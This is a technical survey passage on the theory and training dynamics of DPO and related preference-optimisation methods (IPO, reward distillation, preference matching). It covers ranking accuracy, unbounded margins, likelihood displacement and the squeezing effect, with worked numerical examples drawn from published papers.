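With a reference probability of 0.01 and β = 1, the perfectly fitted policy gives w a probability of 0.029, so the rejected response remains 33 times as probable as the preferred one. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, state the general condition. The optimal policy ranks w first only if

log(π_ref(w)/π_ref(l)) > -(r(w) - r(l))/β

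In the example, this requires β to be below log 3 / log 99, or about 0.24.

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which a trained model gives the preferred response at least as much probability as the rejected one. Llama 2 7B Chat, Gemma 7B IT and Zephyr 7B DPO all scored below 60% across common preference datasets. The models date from 2023 and early 2024, so the results are weak evidence about current systems.

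The odds formula gives the accuracy that a perfectly optimised model would have reached with the same reference. On AlpacaFarm's validation data, four preference-trained models had accuracies of 40% to 42%, while the median ideal accuracy over a range of β values was between 93% and 99%. Unfavourable reference odds therefore explain only a small part of the shortfall from 100%. Most of it arises because training ended far from the minimum of the loss.

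Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset. In the Pythia run, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly when the validation loss reached its minimum. Most of the improvement in the loss came from wider margins on pairs already in the right order.

The DPO loss on a pair can fall a long way without changing the order in which the policy ranks the two responses. Let c = log(π_ref(l)/π_ref(w)), which is positive if the reference prefers the rejected response l to the chosen response w. By a short theorem, the policy ranks the pair correctly exactly when the loss on that pair is at most -log σ(βc). Every pair starts with a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. With β = 0.1 and c = 50, which can happen with long responses, the order changes only when the loss drops to about 0.007.

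Chen and colleagues describe this as a flaw in the DPO objective, but it may be less serious than that. DPO fits the change relative to the reference, and a long answer that annotators like can remain less probable, as an exact string, than a short one without doing any harm. Length seems to explain part of the result, because dividing log-probabilities by length raised the same four models' accuracy to 53% or 54%. But a model samples from its ordinary probabilities, and Chen and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to sample from the length-normalised ones. They also don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality.

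### When DPO and RLHF have the same optimum

Yang and colleagues also claim that DPO and RLHF optimise equivalent objectives if and only if their condition holds for every pair in the data. The two-response example is a counterexample. With a reference probability of 0.01 for w and β = 1, the optimal RLHF policy gives w a probability of 0.029. The average DPO loss reaches its minimum of 0.56 at the same policy, because the difference between the log-ratios there is log 3. The two methods therefore have the same optimum, even though it ranks l first. Replacing the reward with the log-ratio is an algebraic identity that holds whichever response is more probable, so the condition describes when the shared optimum has the right order, not when the methods are equivalent.

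Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) prove in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that if some reward function minimises the Bradley-Terry loss, the policy that RLHF derives from it also minimises the DPO loss. This condition places no requirement on the quality of the reference, and the result holds even if people's preferences do not follow Bradley-Terry. The proof relies on the Bradley-Terry loss of any reward function being equal to the DPO loss of its optimal policy, and on every policy being optimal for some reward function.

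The result assumes that both methods use the same pairs in the same proportions, with the same reference and β, and that both reach their optimum. If the comparisons don't determine how much total probability each group of responses gets, both methods have the same set of optimal solutions, but the two optimisers may still reach different solutions in that set. For whole policies to be equivalent, Yang and colleagues also require the pairs for each prompt to form a connected comparison graph. They expect ordinary datasets to meet this requirement, but a dataset with one pair per prompt connects only the two responses in that pair.

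The phrase "if some reward function minimises the Bradley-Terry loss" excludes the common case in which the best scores are infinite. A section below covers that case.

### Preference collapse and preference matching

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, object to the presence of π_ref in the optimum. They want the model's probabilities to match people's preferences. A restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish, for instance, needs to know whether customers are split 90 to 10 or 20 to 80. Their target, the preference-matching policy, is

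π(y) = exp(r(y)) / (sum over all y' of exp(r(y')))

For two responses, this gives w a probability equal to its win rate, which is 75% in the example. The RLHF optimum does so only when β is 1 and the reference model gives both responses equal probability. Xiao and colleagues call the difference an algorithmic bias because it remains even when the reward model is perfect. They also show that replacing the KL penalty with another f-divergence does not remove it.

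In the extreme case, called preference collapse, the reference probability of w approaches 0 or 1 with β fixed, and the policy's probability approaches the same value regardless of the annotators' preferences. Xiao and colleagues sampled two responses per prompt and compared their probabilities under a Llama-2-7B reference model. One response usually had nearly all of the relative probability, while the reward model's preference probabilities for the same responses were much more even. They suspect that differences in response length are responsible.

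Their remedy is a different regulariser. Suppose that the developer maximises the sum of π_i (r_i + R(π_i)) over responses i, where R is an unknown function of the response's probability. At the optimum, the derivative with respect to each π_i must equal the same constant:

r_i + R(π_i) + π_i R'(π_i) = constant

For the matching policy, r_i = log π_i + constant. Substituting this gives R + πR' = -log π + constant. The left side is the derivative of πR, so integrating and dividing by π yields

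R(π) = -log π + C₁ + C₂/π

The constants C₁ and C₂ do not affect the optimum. C₁ adds the same amount for every policy, and so does C₂/π, because multiplying it by π and summing over k responses always gives kC₂. The average of the remaining term, -log π, is the entropy. The matching policy therefore maximises expected reward plus entropy, which gives the same optimum as ordinary RLHF with β = 1 and a uniform reference over all responses.

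That uniform reference works poorly with real text. When Xiao and colleagues trained the small model OPT-1.3B with the plain version, its perplexity was 2,344, compared with about 7 for ordinary RLHF. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so coherent text has a low value. The gap was much smaller for Llama-2-7B, at 7.15 compared with 5.48.

This kind of failure is likely because the response space is so large. There are roughly 10^470 possible sequences of 100 tokens. Even if 10^100 of them were sensible, their scores would have to exceed those of the rest by about 850 for them to receive half of the total probability. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that gap means a sensible sequence is preferred to one of the others at odds of e^850 to 1, which no collection of labels could establish.

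The practical version uses the reference model again. It uses -log π for responses with π_ref(y) at or above a threshold α, and the usual -log(π/π_ref) for the others. Xiao and colleagues prove a matching result for the responses above the threshold. As written, the threshold applies to whole responses, so α = 0.3 would admit at most three per prompt, and a 200-token response would almost never qualify. The experiments use values of α from 0.1 to 0.5, which make more sense if the program applies the threshold to each token. The theorem does not directly cover that procedure.

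Xiao and colleagues measured success by the KL divergence between the model's relative preference for two sampled responses and the reward model's. At β = 1, the conditional version reduced it from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. A divergence of 1.57 is still large, about the same as if the model put all its probability on a response that the reward model gives 21%. For β below 1, they divide the scores by β before computing the target. At β = 0.1, this turns a 75% preference into a target of 99.998%, so only the results at β = 1 concern the annotators' own shares.

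The outputs also changed in ways that have little to do with matching. For Llama-2-7B at β = 1 and α = 0.3, average length rose from 108 to 254 tokens, while the reported entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79. These entropies are too small for whole responses this long, so they are presumably averages per token. Multiplying them by length gives a rise in total entropy per response from about 113 to 201 nats. Part of the extra entropy therefore comes from longer text, as one would expect from a bonus that grows with every additional uncertain token.

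Xiao and colleagues limit their proposal to prompts that have no single correct answer. Even for those prompts, a developer has to know what probabilities the reference already assigns. If w is preferred 75% of the time and the reference already gives it 75%, training at β = 1 would raise it to 90%.

### Keeping the reference's influence

Chen and colleagues tested what happens when one turns the reference's influence up or down. They multiplied the reference term in the DPO loss by a factor γ. Setting the derivative of the average loss to zero gives a modified odds formula:

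π(w)/π(l) = (π_ref(w)/π_ref(l))^γ × (p/(1 - p))^(1/β)

Setting γ = 1 gives ordinary DPO, and setting γ = 0 removes the reference model. Pythia 2.8B was trained with nine values of γ from 0 to 2, and GPT-4 judged responses to 500 training prompts.

Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together while the weights stayed close to the reference model's. Farther from the reference, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell. The same reversal occurred within a single ordinary DPO run while the test loss was still falling. With a larger γ, the two measures moved together. Chen and colleagues suspect that strong optimisation of the margins damages abilities the model acquired in pretraining.

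The evidence comes from one model and one dataset, but it agrees with the failure of plain preference matching. The reference contains nearly all the information about which strings are sensible text, and preference labels can't replace that information. The reference's odds between two sensible responses are much less trustworthy, since they depend on length and phrasing. Changing γ or β does not separate the information about sensible text from these odds, because each applies one exponent to all responses. The threshold in the conditional method is an attempt to separate them.

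Developers can also change the reference model. Many pipelines first fine-tune it on the preferred responses, but this may not correct the reference odds. When Chen and colleagues did this with several pretrained models, ranking accuracy did not increase significantly. They consider this unsurprising, since such training never shows the model which response is worse.

### One label per pair

Most preference datasets have one label per pair, so the observed win rate is 100% and the log-odds are infinite. The loss on a single label, -log σ(s(w) - s(l)), keeps falling as the difference grows, so it has no minimum at any finite difference. Azar and colleagues point out that the KL penalty then has no influence on the optimum, since π(l) goes to zero for every value of β. The same problem often occurs with a few labels per pair. If 80% of people prefer w, three independent labels will all favour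 w 51% of the time.

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, work out the consequences for a whole dataset. They assume that no response occurs in more than one pair and that each response has its own adjustable parameter. For every pair and every β, the ratio

[π(w)/π_ref(w)] / [π(l)/π_ref(l)]

then goes to infinity at every global minimum. A corollary describes the minimisers. A policy reaches the lowest possible loss, in the limit, exactly when the rejected responses have no probability left and each preferred response has some. The amount doesn't matter. A policy could give every preferred response a probability of 10^-12, put almost everything else on text that appears nowhere in the dataset, and minimise the loss just as well as a policy that always gives a preferred response.

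Fisch and colleagues observe that β can limit how fast training approaches such a solution but cannot change the solution itself. β still matters a great deal when training stops early. Reducing the loss on a pair to 0.01 requires s(w) - s(l) to reach 4.6. At that point the ratio of the two probabilities has grown by a factor of 100 if β = 1, and by a factor of about 10^20 if β = 0.1. With early stopping, the distance from the reference therefore depends on β, the learning rate and the stopping point.

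The assumption of one parameter per response is strong. Suppose instead that a model could distinguish answers only by whether they are concise, and that the concise answer won 750 of 1,000 pairs, each labelled once. The shared margin that minimises the loss would be log 3, the same as if a single pair had received all 1,000 labels. Generalisation across prompts can therefore substitute for repeated labels on the same pair. But a network that can also memorise individual pairs can lower the loss further by widening each margin separately, and Fisch and colleagues argue that models with billions of parameters and far fewer labels can do this. Real runs lie somewhere between the two cases.

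For a fixed set of responses, one can check in advance whether finite scores exist. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, turn Ford's condition from the previous section into a procedure. Draw an arrow from each winner to each response it has beaten, and then look for paths that follow the arrows:

- If paths lead from i to j and from j to i, the fitted win rate lies strictly between 0 and 1.
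- If paths lead only from i to j, the fitted probability that i wins is 1.
- If no path leads either way, the labels leave the win rate arbitrary.

All scores are finite when there is a path from every response to every other. A standard algorithm finds these paths in time that grows with the cube of the number of responses.

This test is stricter than requiring the comparison graph to be connected. If A beats B once and A beats C once, all three are connected, but no path leads from B to C or back, so the ratio between B and C remains undetermined while both probabilities go to zero. Hong and colleagues' third cause of multiple minimisers, a winner shared by all the pairs, is real in this form. By contrast, if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, with one label each, paths lead from every response to every other. The best Bradley-Terry fit then gives all three the same score, and DPO returns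 the reference odds.

Fitting the reward model in RLHF leads to the same infinite scores. Azar and colleagues argue that the problem is less severe in practice because developers regularise the reward model, which leaves it underfitted. Its scores stay finite, so the KL penalty still affects the policy. DPO has no separate reward model to underfit, so it lacks this protection unless the developer regularises the policy in some other way or stops training early.

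### Bounding the margin

Azar and colleagues trace the runaway margin to the log-odds scale. On that scale, raising a win rate from 50% to 75% is worth 1.1, raising it from 99% to 99.9% is worth 2.3, and the last step to 100% is worth infinitely much. Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), maximises the average win rate itself minus the usual KL penalty. A win rate cannot exceed one, so the penalty never becomes negligible. For a labelled pair, the resulting loss is, up to a constant factor,

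(h - 1/(2β))², where h = log(π(w)/π_ref(w)) - log(π(l)/π_ref(l))

β determines how far the policy moves from the reference model under the loss in "A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences", which writes τ for β. With one label for a pair of responses, the best value of h, the log of the factor by which training multiplies the ratio of their probabilities, is 1/(2β). The ratio therefore grows by a factor of 1.6 at β = 1 and 148 at β = 0.1.

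"A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences" compares DPO and IPO on an example with three responses and one label per pair, in which a beat b, b beat c, and a beat c. DPO put all the probability on a for every β tested. IPO stayed close to the uniform reference when β was large.

IPO also changes the result when the same pair is labeled repeatedly. If w wins with probability p, the average loss is lowest at h = (2p - 1)/(2β). A 75% preference then multiplies the reference odds by 1.28 at β = 1 and by 12 at β = 0.1, whereas DPO multiplies them by 3 and 59,049. If the reference model gives both responses equal probability, no single β makes IPO reproduce every win rate. When each response is compared with several others, the optimum depends on each response's average win rate against the responses the developer sampled, so a different sampling scheme gives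 a different policy.

A bounded margin does not guarantee better responses either. Yang and colleagues compared several methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct using the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark. The length-corrected win rates were 20.4% for IPO, 25.1% for DPO, and 26.6% for their own method, which adds a margin so that the preferred response ranks first. Differences of this size may partly reflect how well each method was tuned.

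Bounding the margin does not fix the group masses either. Azar and colleagues give an example with a uniform reference over three responses, but only y₁ and y₂ appear in comparisons. With one-sided labels and β = 0.1, the IPO loss is minimized when y₁ is 148 times as likely as y₂, whether y₃ has a probability of 0.001 or 0.999. Their uniqueness theorem therefore assumes that the sampled pairs cover every response the reference can give.

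Fisch and colleagues bound the margin by another route, reward distillation. The developer first trains a reward model r and then fits the policy to its score differences by minimising the average of

(r(y₁) - r(y₂) - [s(y₁) - s(y₂)])²

where s is β times the log-ratio, as before. The reward model assigns finite scores, so the target is finite too. But "finite" can still mean very large. A reward model trained for too long on one-sided labels will produce huge differences, and distillation will copy them, so the protection depends on how the developer regularises the reward model.

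Distillation needs no human labels on its pairs, so the developer can generate any number of them, including pairs that link groups the annotators never compared. Fisch and colleagues prove that distillation produces the optimal RLHF policy if the pairs cover all possible responses. If the developer reuses only the original preference pairs, the group masses remain as undetermined as under DPO. With additional pairs, the reward model's extrapolation determines them.

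Another proposal in the same paper does fix them. It adds a multiple of KL(π_ref ‖ π) to the DPO or distillation loss, which reverses the direction of the KL penalty in RLHF. This divergence splits into a part for the group masses and a part for the shares within groups:

KL(π_ref ‖ π) = KL between the group masses + sum over k of M_ref,k × KL(q_ref,k ‖ q_k)

Here M_ref,k is the reference's mass for group k, and q_ref,k contains its shares within that group. The DPO loss depends only on the shares, so only the first part of the added term depends on the group masses, and its minimum is at M_k = M_ref,k. When each response has its own adjustable probability, any positive weight on the added term therefore returns every group mass to its reference value. In the four-response example of the previous section, the group {A, B} would keep its mass of 0.70. The added term also prevents margins from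 growing indefinitely, because it goes to infinity as π(l) approaches zero. It adds no information about what people prefer, so this solution is only as good as the reference's masses.

Fisch and colleagues tested these methods on summaries, using one reward model as an oracle to label the pairs and score the trained policies. They varied the share of pairs in which the longer summary won from 20% to 80%. Distillation performed about as well as DPO and IPO on unbiased data and better than both on biased data, especially in the versions with the added KL term. Using an oracle makes the comparison clean, but the results don't show how the methods would perform with inconsistent human labels.

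### Losses without a reference model

Some losses omit π_ref. Chen and colleagues list SLiC-HF, contrastive preference optimisation and the pairwise cringe loss, which use the difference log π(w) - log π(l), and SimPO, which replaces the reference terms with a target margin. For a logistic loss without an added margin, omitting π_ref corresponds to setting γ = 0 in the modified odds formula, so the fitted ratio π(w)/π(l) is (p/(1 - p))^(1/β).

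Every pair then has, in effect, a reference that gives both responses equal probability. A tie pulls the two responses towards equal probability instead of preserving their original odds. In the earlier example with ten additional tokens, a tie would raise the longer response's probability by a factor of 1,024 relative to the shorter one's. A target margin specifies how far the winner should lead, but it contains no information about which strings are plausible.

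In practice that information comes from the starting weights. Training usually begins from the supervised fine-tuned model, and if it stops early the policy stays near that model, even though the loss contains no reference. These losses also depend only on differences between compared responses, so the starting point and the course of training still determine the group masses.

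## Tracking where probability moves during training

The loss leaves the mass of each connected group free, yet every trained model gives each group some definite probability. A table model, with one adjustable logit z(y) for every response, is simple enough to show how gradient descent arrives at that number. Logits are unnormalised log-probabilities:

π(y) = exp(z(y)) / (sum over all y' of exp(z(y')))

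### Conserved logits

The normalising sum cancels from log π(w) - log π(l), so the DPO loss on a pair depends only on the difference in logits, z(w) - z(l). One step of gradient descent with learning rate η raises z(w) by ηβ(1 - a), lowers z(l) by the same amount, and leaves all other logits unchanged. Here a is the win rate that the current policy implies for w, so the steps shrink as the policy fits the label better.

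When training raises one logit, it lowers another in the same connected group by the same amount, so the sum of the logits in each group stays constant regardless of the order in which the labels arrive. *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2025) derives the same equal and opposite updates for any model in which the gradients of different logits are about equal in length and nearly orthogonal.

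In the four-response example, the reference probabilities of A, B, C and D are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. To fit the labels, the log-odds of A over B must grow by log 3 and those of C over D must stay the same. If training starts from the reference, A's logit rises by half of log 3, or 0.55, and B's falls by the same amount. This multiplies A's weight by √3 and divides B's by √3, so the weights become 0.693, 0.173, 0.2 and 0.1. Dividing by their sum, 1.166, gives final probabilities of 0.594, 0.149, 0.172 and 0.086.

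A and B end with a combined probability of 0.743, up from 0.70, and the entropy is 1.60 bits. C and D have lost probability although nobody compared them with A or B. This policy is the RLHF optimum if scores average zero within each group, with A at 0.55, B at -0.55, and C and D at 0. Under those scores, C would be preferred to B 63% of the time, but that figure comes entirely from the starting logits and the update rule.

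Starting from different probabilities changes the final distribution, even with the same labels, reference and loss. If all four responses start at 0.25 and the reference is unchanged, training ends at 0.433, 0.108, 0.306 and 0.153, so A and B together have a probability of only 0.54. The optimiser also affects the result. Adam, a common choice for language models, divides each parameter's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. Two logits that appear only in one pair have equal and opposite gradients, so their sum still stays constant. In a chain of comparisons A-B and B-C, the gradients differ in size, and the sum of the three logits usually drifts.

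With a single pair, the preferred response always gains in a table model. Suppose its logit has risen by d and the rejected response's has fallen by d. If π₀ denotes the starting probabilities and r the total for all other responses, then

π(w) = π₀(w) / (π₀(w) + π₀(l) exp(-2d) + r exp(-d))

The denominator shrinks as d grows, so π(w) rises. With a one-sided label, d grows without limit and π(w) approaches 1, even though the loss could be just as low with π(w) near 0. So when training on one pair lowers the probability of the preferred response in a language model, the cause must involve parameters that several responses share.

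When a prompt has several pairs, a response's probability can fall even without any sharing. If C beat D 52% of the time in the example, C would end at 0.178, below its starting 0.2, because A gains so much more. But most preference datasets have one pair per prompt.

### Unseen responses in small synthetic studies

In a table model, the weight of a response outside the data never changes, so its probability rises only if the total weight of the compared responses falls. That total has a lower limit because the sum of the compared responses' logits is fixed. This fixes the geometric mean of their weights, and the arithmetic mean is never below the geometric mean. If the compared responses start with equal probabilities, their total weight is already at this limit, so training can only raise it and lower the probability of responses outside the data.

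An early experiment showed a large gain instead. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained a small neural network on eight prompts with eight possible responses each. Each prompt had one correct response, and the preference data covered only some of the pairs. DPO raised the probability of one response outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23. A table model could do this only if the total weight fell to 0.48, with the combined weight of the other seven responses falling from 0.89 to 0.37. Unless the reference probabilities of those seven were very uneven, the network's shared parameters must have contributed.

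Xu and colleagues blame the narrow coverage of the data. They compared DPO with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm most often used in RLHF. PPO's reward model also overrated some unseen responses, but PPO samples from the policy during training, so the KL penalty acts on those responses directly. To prove that DPO has solutions that PPO excludes, they give an example with three responses, whose reference probabilities are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and a single label that prefers the first response to the second. A policy with probabilities 0.1, 0 and 0.9 minimises the DPO loss, although the reference never produces the third response.

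Ma and colleagues dispute this example, proving that DPO leaves an unseen response at zero probability if the reference gives it zero. Both can be correct, because their theorem is about the path of training and the example is about the set of minimisers. In a tabular model that starts from the reference, a logit of minus infinity stays at minus infinity, so gradient descent never reaches the policy in the example. A reference probability of zero cannot arise when the reference model applies a softmax to finite logits.

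The same reply includes a milder simulation with 20 prompts and 20 responses, in which a response's quality decreases smoothly with its distance from the best one. Ma and colleagues hid none, 20% or 40% of the prompt-response combinations from training, and DPO's average reward was 4.28, 3.98 and 4.71 respectively. They saw no apparent problem with unseen responses, and suspect that the earlier result depended on treating all responses but one as equally bad. They may be right, but average reward doesn't measure how much probability the hidden responses gained, and some of those responses were good answers. The simulation also didn't start from an untrained policy, because they had produced the reference model with 300 steps of DPO.

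In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) point out that if the combined probability of the chosen and rejected responses falls, responses outside the pair must gain exactly as much, and they report confirming such a shift in their experiments. They attribute this shift to the loss, whose slope with respect to π(l) grows like 1/π(l) as the rejected response becomes rare. Ma and colleagues describe the same asymmetry as a gradient imbalance. The asymmetry appears in derivatives with respect to probabilities, but training adjusts logits through the network's weights, and the loss's gradients with respect to the two logits are equal in size. The asymmetry alone therefore can't make the chosen response less likely.

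### When shared parameters lower the preferred response

Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of log π(w) and log π(l) with respect to all the model's parameters. A DPO step moves the parameters in the direction g_w - g_l. For a small step, the changes in the two log-probabilities are proportional to

- ‖g_w‖² - g_w · g_l for the preferred response
- g_w · g_l - ‖g_l‖² for the rejected response

*Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs* (Jian, Yang and colleagues, 2025) states this result in terms of probabilities. Subtracting the second expression from the first gives ‖g_w - g_l‖², which is never negative, so the margin cannot shrink. But the probability of the preferred response falls whenever g_w · g_l is larger than ‖g_w‖².

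With two parameters, g_w = (1, 0) and g_l = (2, 1) meet this condition. The step is in the direction (-1, -1), which lowers log π(w) by the step size and log π(l) by three times the step size. The loss improves because the rejected response's log probability falls more. In a table model, ‖g_w‖² - g_w · g_l equals 1 - π(w) + π(l), which is always positive.

The sign of the first expression can change during a run. Jian and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with DPO and recorded both expressions. The preferred responses' log-probability rose slowly at first and then fell, as the first expression went from positive to negative. The rejected responses' log-probability fell throughout. An early rise in the preferred responses' log-probability therefore does not guarantee that it will keep rising.

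According to a corollary in the same paper, the preferred response's probability cannot fall by more than the rejected one's. This is true of log-probabilities but not of probabilities. If w has probability 0.5 and l has 0.01, the example above lowers w's probability by about 17 times as much as l's.

### Likelihood displacement

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for training in which the loss and the average log-probability of the preferred responses both fall. Earlier work had suggested that limited model capacity, large datasets or long responses were responsible. To exclude these causes, Razin and colleagues trained models on a single prompt with two single-token responses.

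The prompts came from the Persona dataset, in which the model has to state whether it agrees with a sentence. Each model had one epoch of supervised fine-tuning on the preferred tokens and was then trained with DPO on one randomly chosen prompt. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during a run, averaged over ten runs.

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Preferred token's probability | Notable tokens that gained |
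| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | No with a leading space, Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | no, yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | yes, Yes with a leading space |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | sure, Maybe, No, Never |

The preferred response's probability fell most in Llama-3-8B, from 0.99 to 0.03, but the tokens that became more likely had the same meaning. Razin and colleagues call such a shift benign. They call it catastrophic when probability moves to much worse responses. For example, training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" made "Yes" more likely.

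To see how this happens, consider how a language model computes its next-token logits. The network turns the text so far into a vector h, the hidden embedding. Each token y has its own vector W_y, the unembedding, and its logit is W_y · h. For single-token responses, a DPO step changes two things:

1. It moves W_w towards h and W_l away from h. By itself, this raises one logit and lowers the other equally, as in the table model.
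2. It moves h in the direction W_w - W_l. This changes the logit of every token z in proportion to W_z · (W_w - W_l).

The movement of h can lower the preferred token's probability. Suppose the unembeddings have one dimension, which measures how strongly a token expresses refusal, with "No" at 2, "Never" at 3 and "Yes" at -2. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves h in the direction 2 - 3 = -1, away from refusal. The logits of "No", "Never" and "Yes" then change by -2, -3 and +2, times the step size. If their probabilities start at 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10 and the step size is 0.5, they end at 0.525, 0.019 and 0.456. The odds of "No" over "Never" have risen from 17 to 28, but "No" has lost probability to "Yes". This calculation holds the unembeddings fixed, whereas in a real step they also move, which partly offsets the fall in "No".

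Razin and colleagues prove that displacement is more severe when the unembeddings of the preferred and rejected tokens are similar, and when those of other likely tokens point in the direction W_w - W_l. For longer responses, the hidden embeddings at each position matter as well. They summarise the effect in the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

CHES = H_w · H_l - ‖H_w‖²

H_w and H_l are the sums of the hidden embeddings over all positions in the two responses. The score has the same form as the gradient condition above, with these sums in place of the gradients. The score sets many coefficients to one, which Razin and colleagues justify with measurements showing that most of them are positive.

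They tested the score by training on subsets of 512 pairs, centred on five percentiles from the lowest scores to the highest. On the UltraFeedback dataset, the probability of the preferred responses fell further in subsets with higher scores, for every model. On the lowest-scoring pairs, it rose. The edit distance between the two responses, which earlier work had proposed as a warning sign, did not predict the fall. High-scoring pairs often had a longer rejected response, so a developer who filters by raw score also selects by length.

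### The squeezing effect

Another explanation starts from the softmax function. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) expresses the effect of one training step on another response as a product of three factors. One is the gap between the current distribution and the target, which determines how the loss pushes the logits. Another measures how strongly a logit change on the training example carries over to the other response. The third converts logit changes into log-probability changes.

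DPO pushes the preferred response up and the rejected one down. In a table model with step size η, the downward push alone lowers the logit of the rejected response l by η(1 - π(l)) and raises the logit of every other response y by ηπ(y), so the most probable of these gets the largest boost.

Suppose that four responses have probabilities 0.90, 0.06, 0.039 and 0.001, and training pushes down the last one, the rejected response l, with η = 1. The probabilities become 0.955, 0.027, 0.017 and 0.0002. The top response gains mostly from the two middle responses, which lose more than half of their probability, because the rejected response started with only 0.001. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. For a small step, a response other than l gains only if its probability exceeds the sum of all the squared probabilities minus π(l). That threshold is 0.81 here, so only the top response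 gains. If the probabilities were 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, the threshold would be 0.06 and all three other responses would gain.

A single small downward push on a rejected response always lowers its probability and raises that of the most probable other response. Ren and Sutherland describe the other effects as trends. Likely responses tend to gain probability and unlikely ones tend to lose it, and the effect is stronger if the distribution is peaked or the rejected response is already improbable.

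These conditions are common in off-policy training, which uses responses that people or other models wrote. On-policy pairs, which developers sample from the model being trained, usually contain more probable responses. During off-policy DPO, all the chosen, rejected and related responses that Ren and Sutherland tracked became less probable, and the decline was worse after longer supervised fine-tuning. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) connects squeezing with repetitive text, because the model is more likely to keep repeating phrases made of frequent tokens as those tokens gain probability.

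### Where the two explanations agree

Razin and colleagues object that squeezing cannot lower the preferred response's probability in the linear model that Ren and Sutherland analyse, where h stays fixed. The upward push on the preferred response w raises its logit by η(1 - π(w)) and lowers the logit of every other response y by ηπ(y). Adding the downward push on the rejected response cancels all the π terms. The net change is +η for the preferred response's logit and -η for the rejected one's, which is the conserved-logit rule again.

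Their single-token experiments support the objection. The preferred token usually started as the most probable one, so squeezing would have raised its probability. Its probability fell instead, which requires the hidden embedding to move.

The cancellation is incomplete for longer responses because the two pushes act on the same next-token distribution only up to the first token where the responses differ. At later positions in the rejected response, only the downward push acts directly, so each of those distributions can be squeezed. Shared parameters can then carry the change into other contexts. Ren and Sutherland caution that the effect is more complicated in real models, where the two pushes carry over to other responses with different strengths.

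Both explanations start from a loss that controls only the difference between two log-probabilities, and both attribute the fall in probability to the part of the update that pushes down the rejected response. In both, the model's state before the step determines which responses outside the pair gain probability. Ren and Sutherland consider the two papers' conclusions compatible, and *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats squeezing and displacement as two names for one phenomenon.

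The distinction between squeezing and displacement through the hidden embeddings matters in practice because the two effects are worst on different kinds of data. Squeezing is worst when the rejected response is improbable. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process images and text, likewise attributes squeezing to rejected responses that are too easy to tell apart from the preferred ones. Displacement is worst when the two responses are similar, as responses sampled from the model being trained often are. Training on such pairs may therefore reduce squeezing but worsen displacement.

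### Measurements on Pythia-410M and larger models

Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, measured all these movements in the same runs. They trained Pythia-410M with DPO on 5,000 pairs from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, starting from a supervised fine-tuned model. The log-probability of the chosen responses fell by 11.90 and that of the rejected responses by 26.35. The margin grew by 14.45, even though the chosen responses became about 150,000 times less probable. The most probable output gained 5.85 in log-probability, while the rest of the distribution lost 24.76.

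On a separate measure, training lowered responses unrelated to the pair by 27.55, slightly more than the rejected ones, even though nobody had judged the unrelated responses.

These runs also tested part of the squeezing explanation. In a variant of the pipeline that Ren and Sutherland proposed, the supervised stage makes the rejected responses more probable before DPO begins. Unrelated responses then fell by 20.27 instead of 27.55, as expected, but the chosen responses still fell by 12.20. In this setting, squeezing seems to explain part of the fall in unrelated responses, but something else seems to cause most of the fall in the chosen ones.

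The fall varied greatly between models and datasets. On the Anthropic data, chosen responses fell by 6.24 for Qwen1.5-7B but only 0.06 for LLaMA-7B, so parameter count does not explain the difference. On UltraFeedback, LLaMA-7B's chosen responses rose by 1.13.

LLaMA-7B may have changed less. Its rejected responses fell by 0.88, apparently on the Anthropic data, which gives a margin of 0.82 compared with 14.45 for Pythia. But the chosen responses also fell by different amounts for each unit of added margin: about 0.07 for LLaMA-7B, 0.8 for Pythia-410M and 1.5 for Qwen1.5-7B. A developer can't assume that results from one model will carry over to another.

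### Whether falling likelihoods are harmful

Some researchers regard a fall as unavoidable. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) reports an argument that DPO must lower the likelihood of the chosen response because the expected log-ratio amounts to a KL divergence with its sign reversed. The identity behind it is

average under π_ref of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) = -KL(π_ref ‖ π)

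The right-hand side is negative whenever the policy differs from the reference, so samples from the reference must become less probable on average, whatever the training method. Extending this argument to the chosen responses alone requires a further assumption, such as that the reference already matches the distribution they come from. Without such an assumption, the chosen responses can become more probable. In the table example, A rises from 0.4 to 0.594 even though the average log-ratio under the reference is -0.10.

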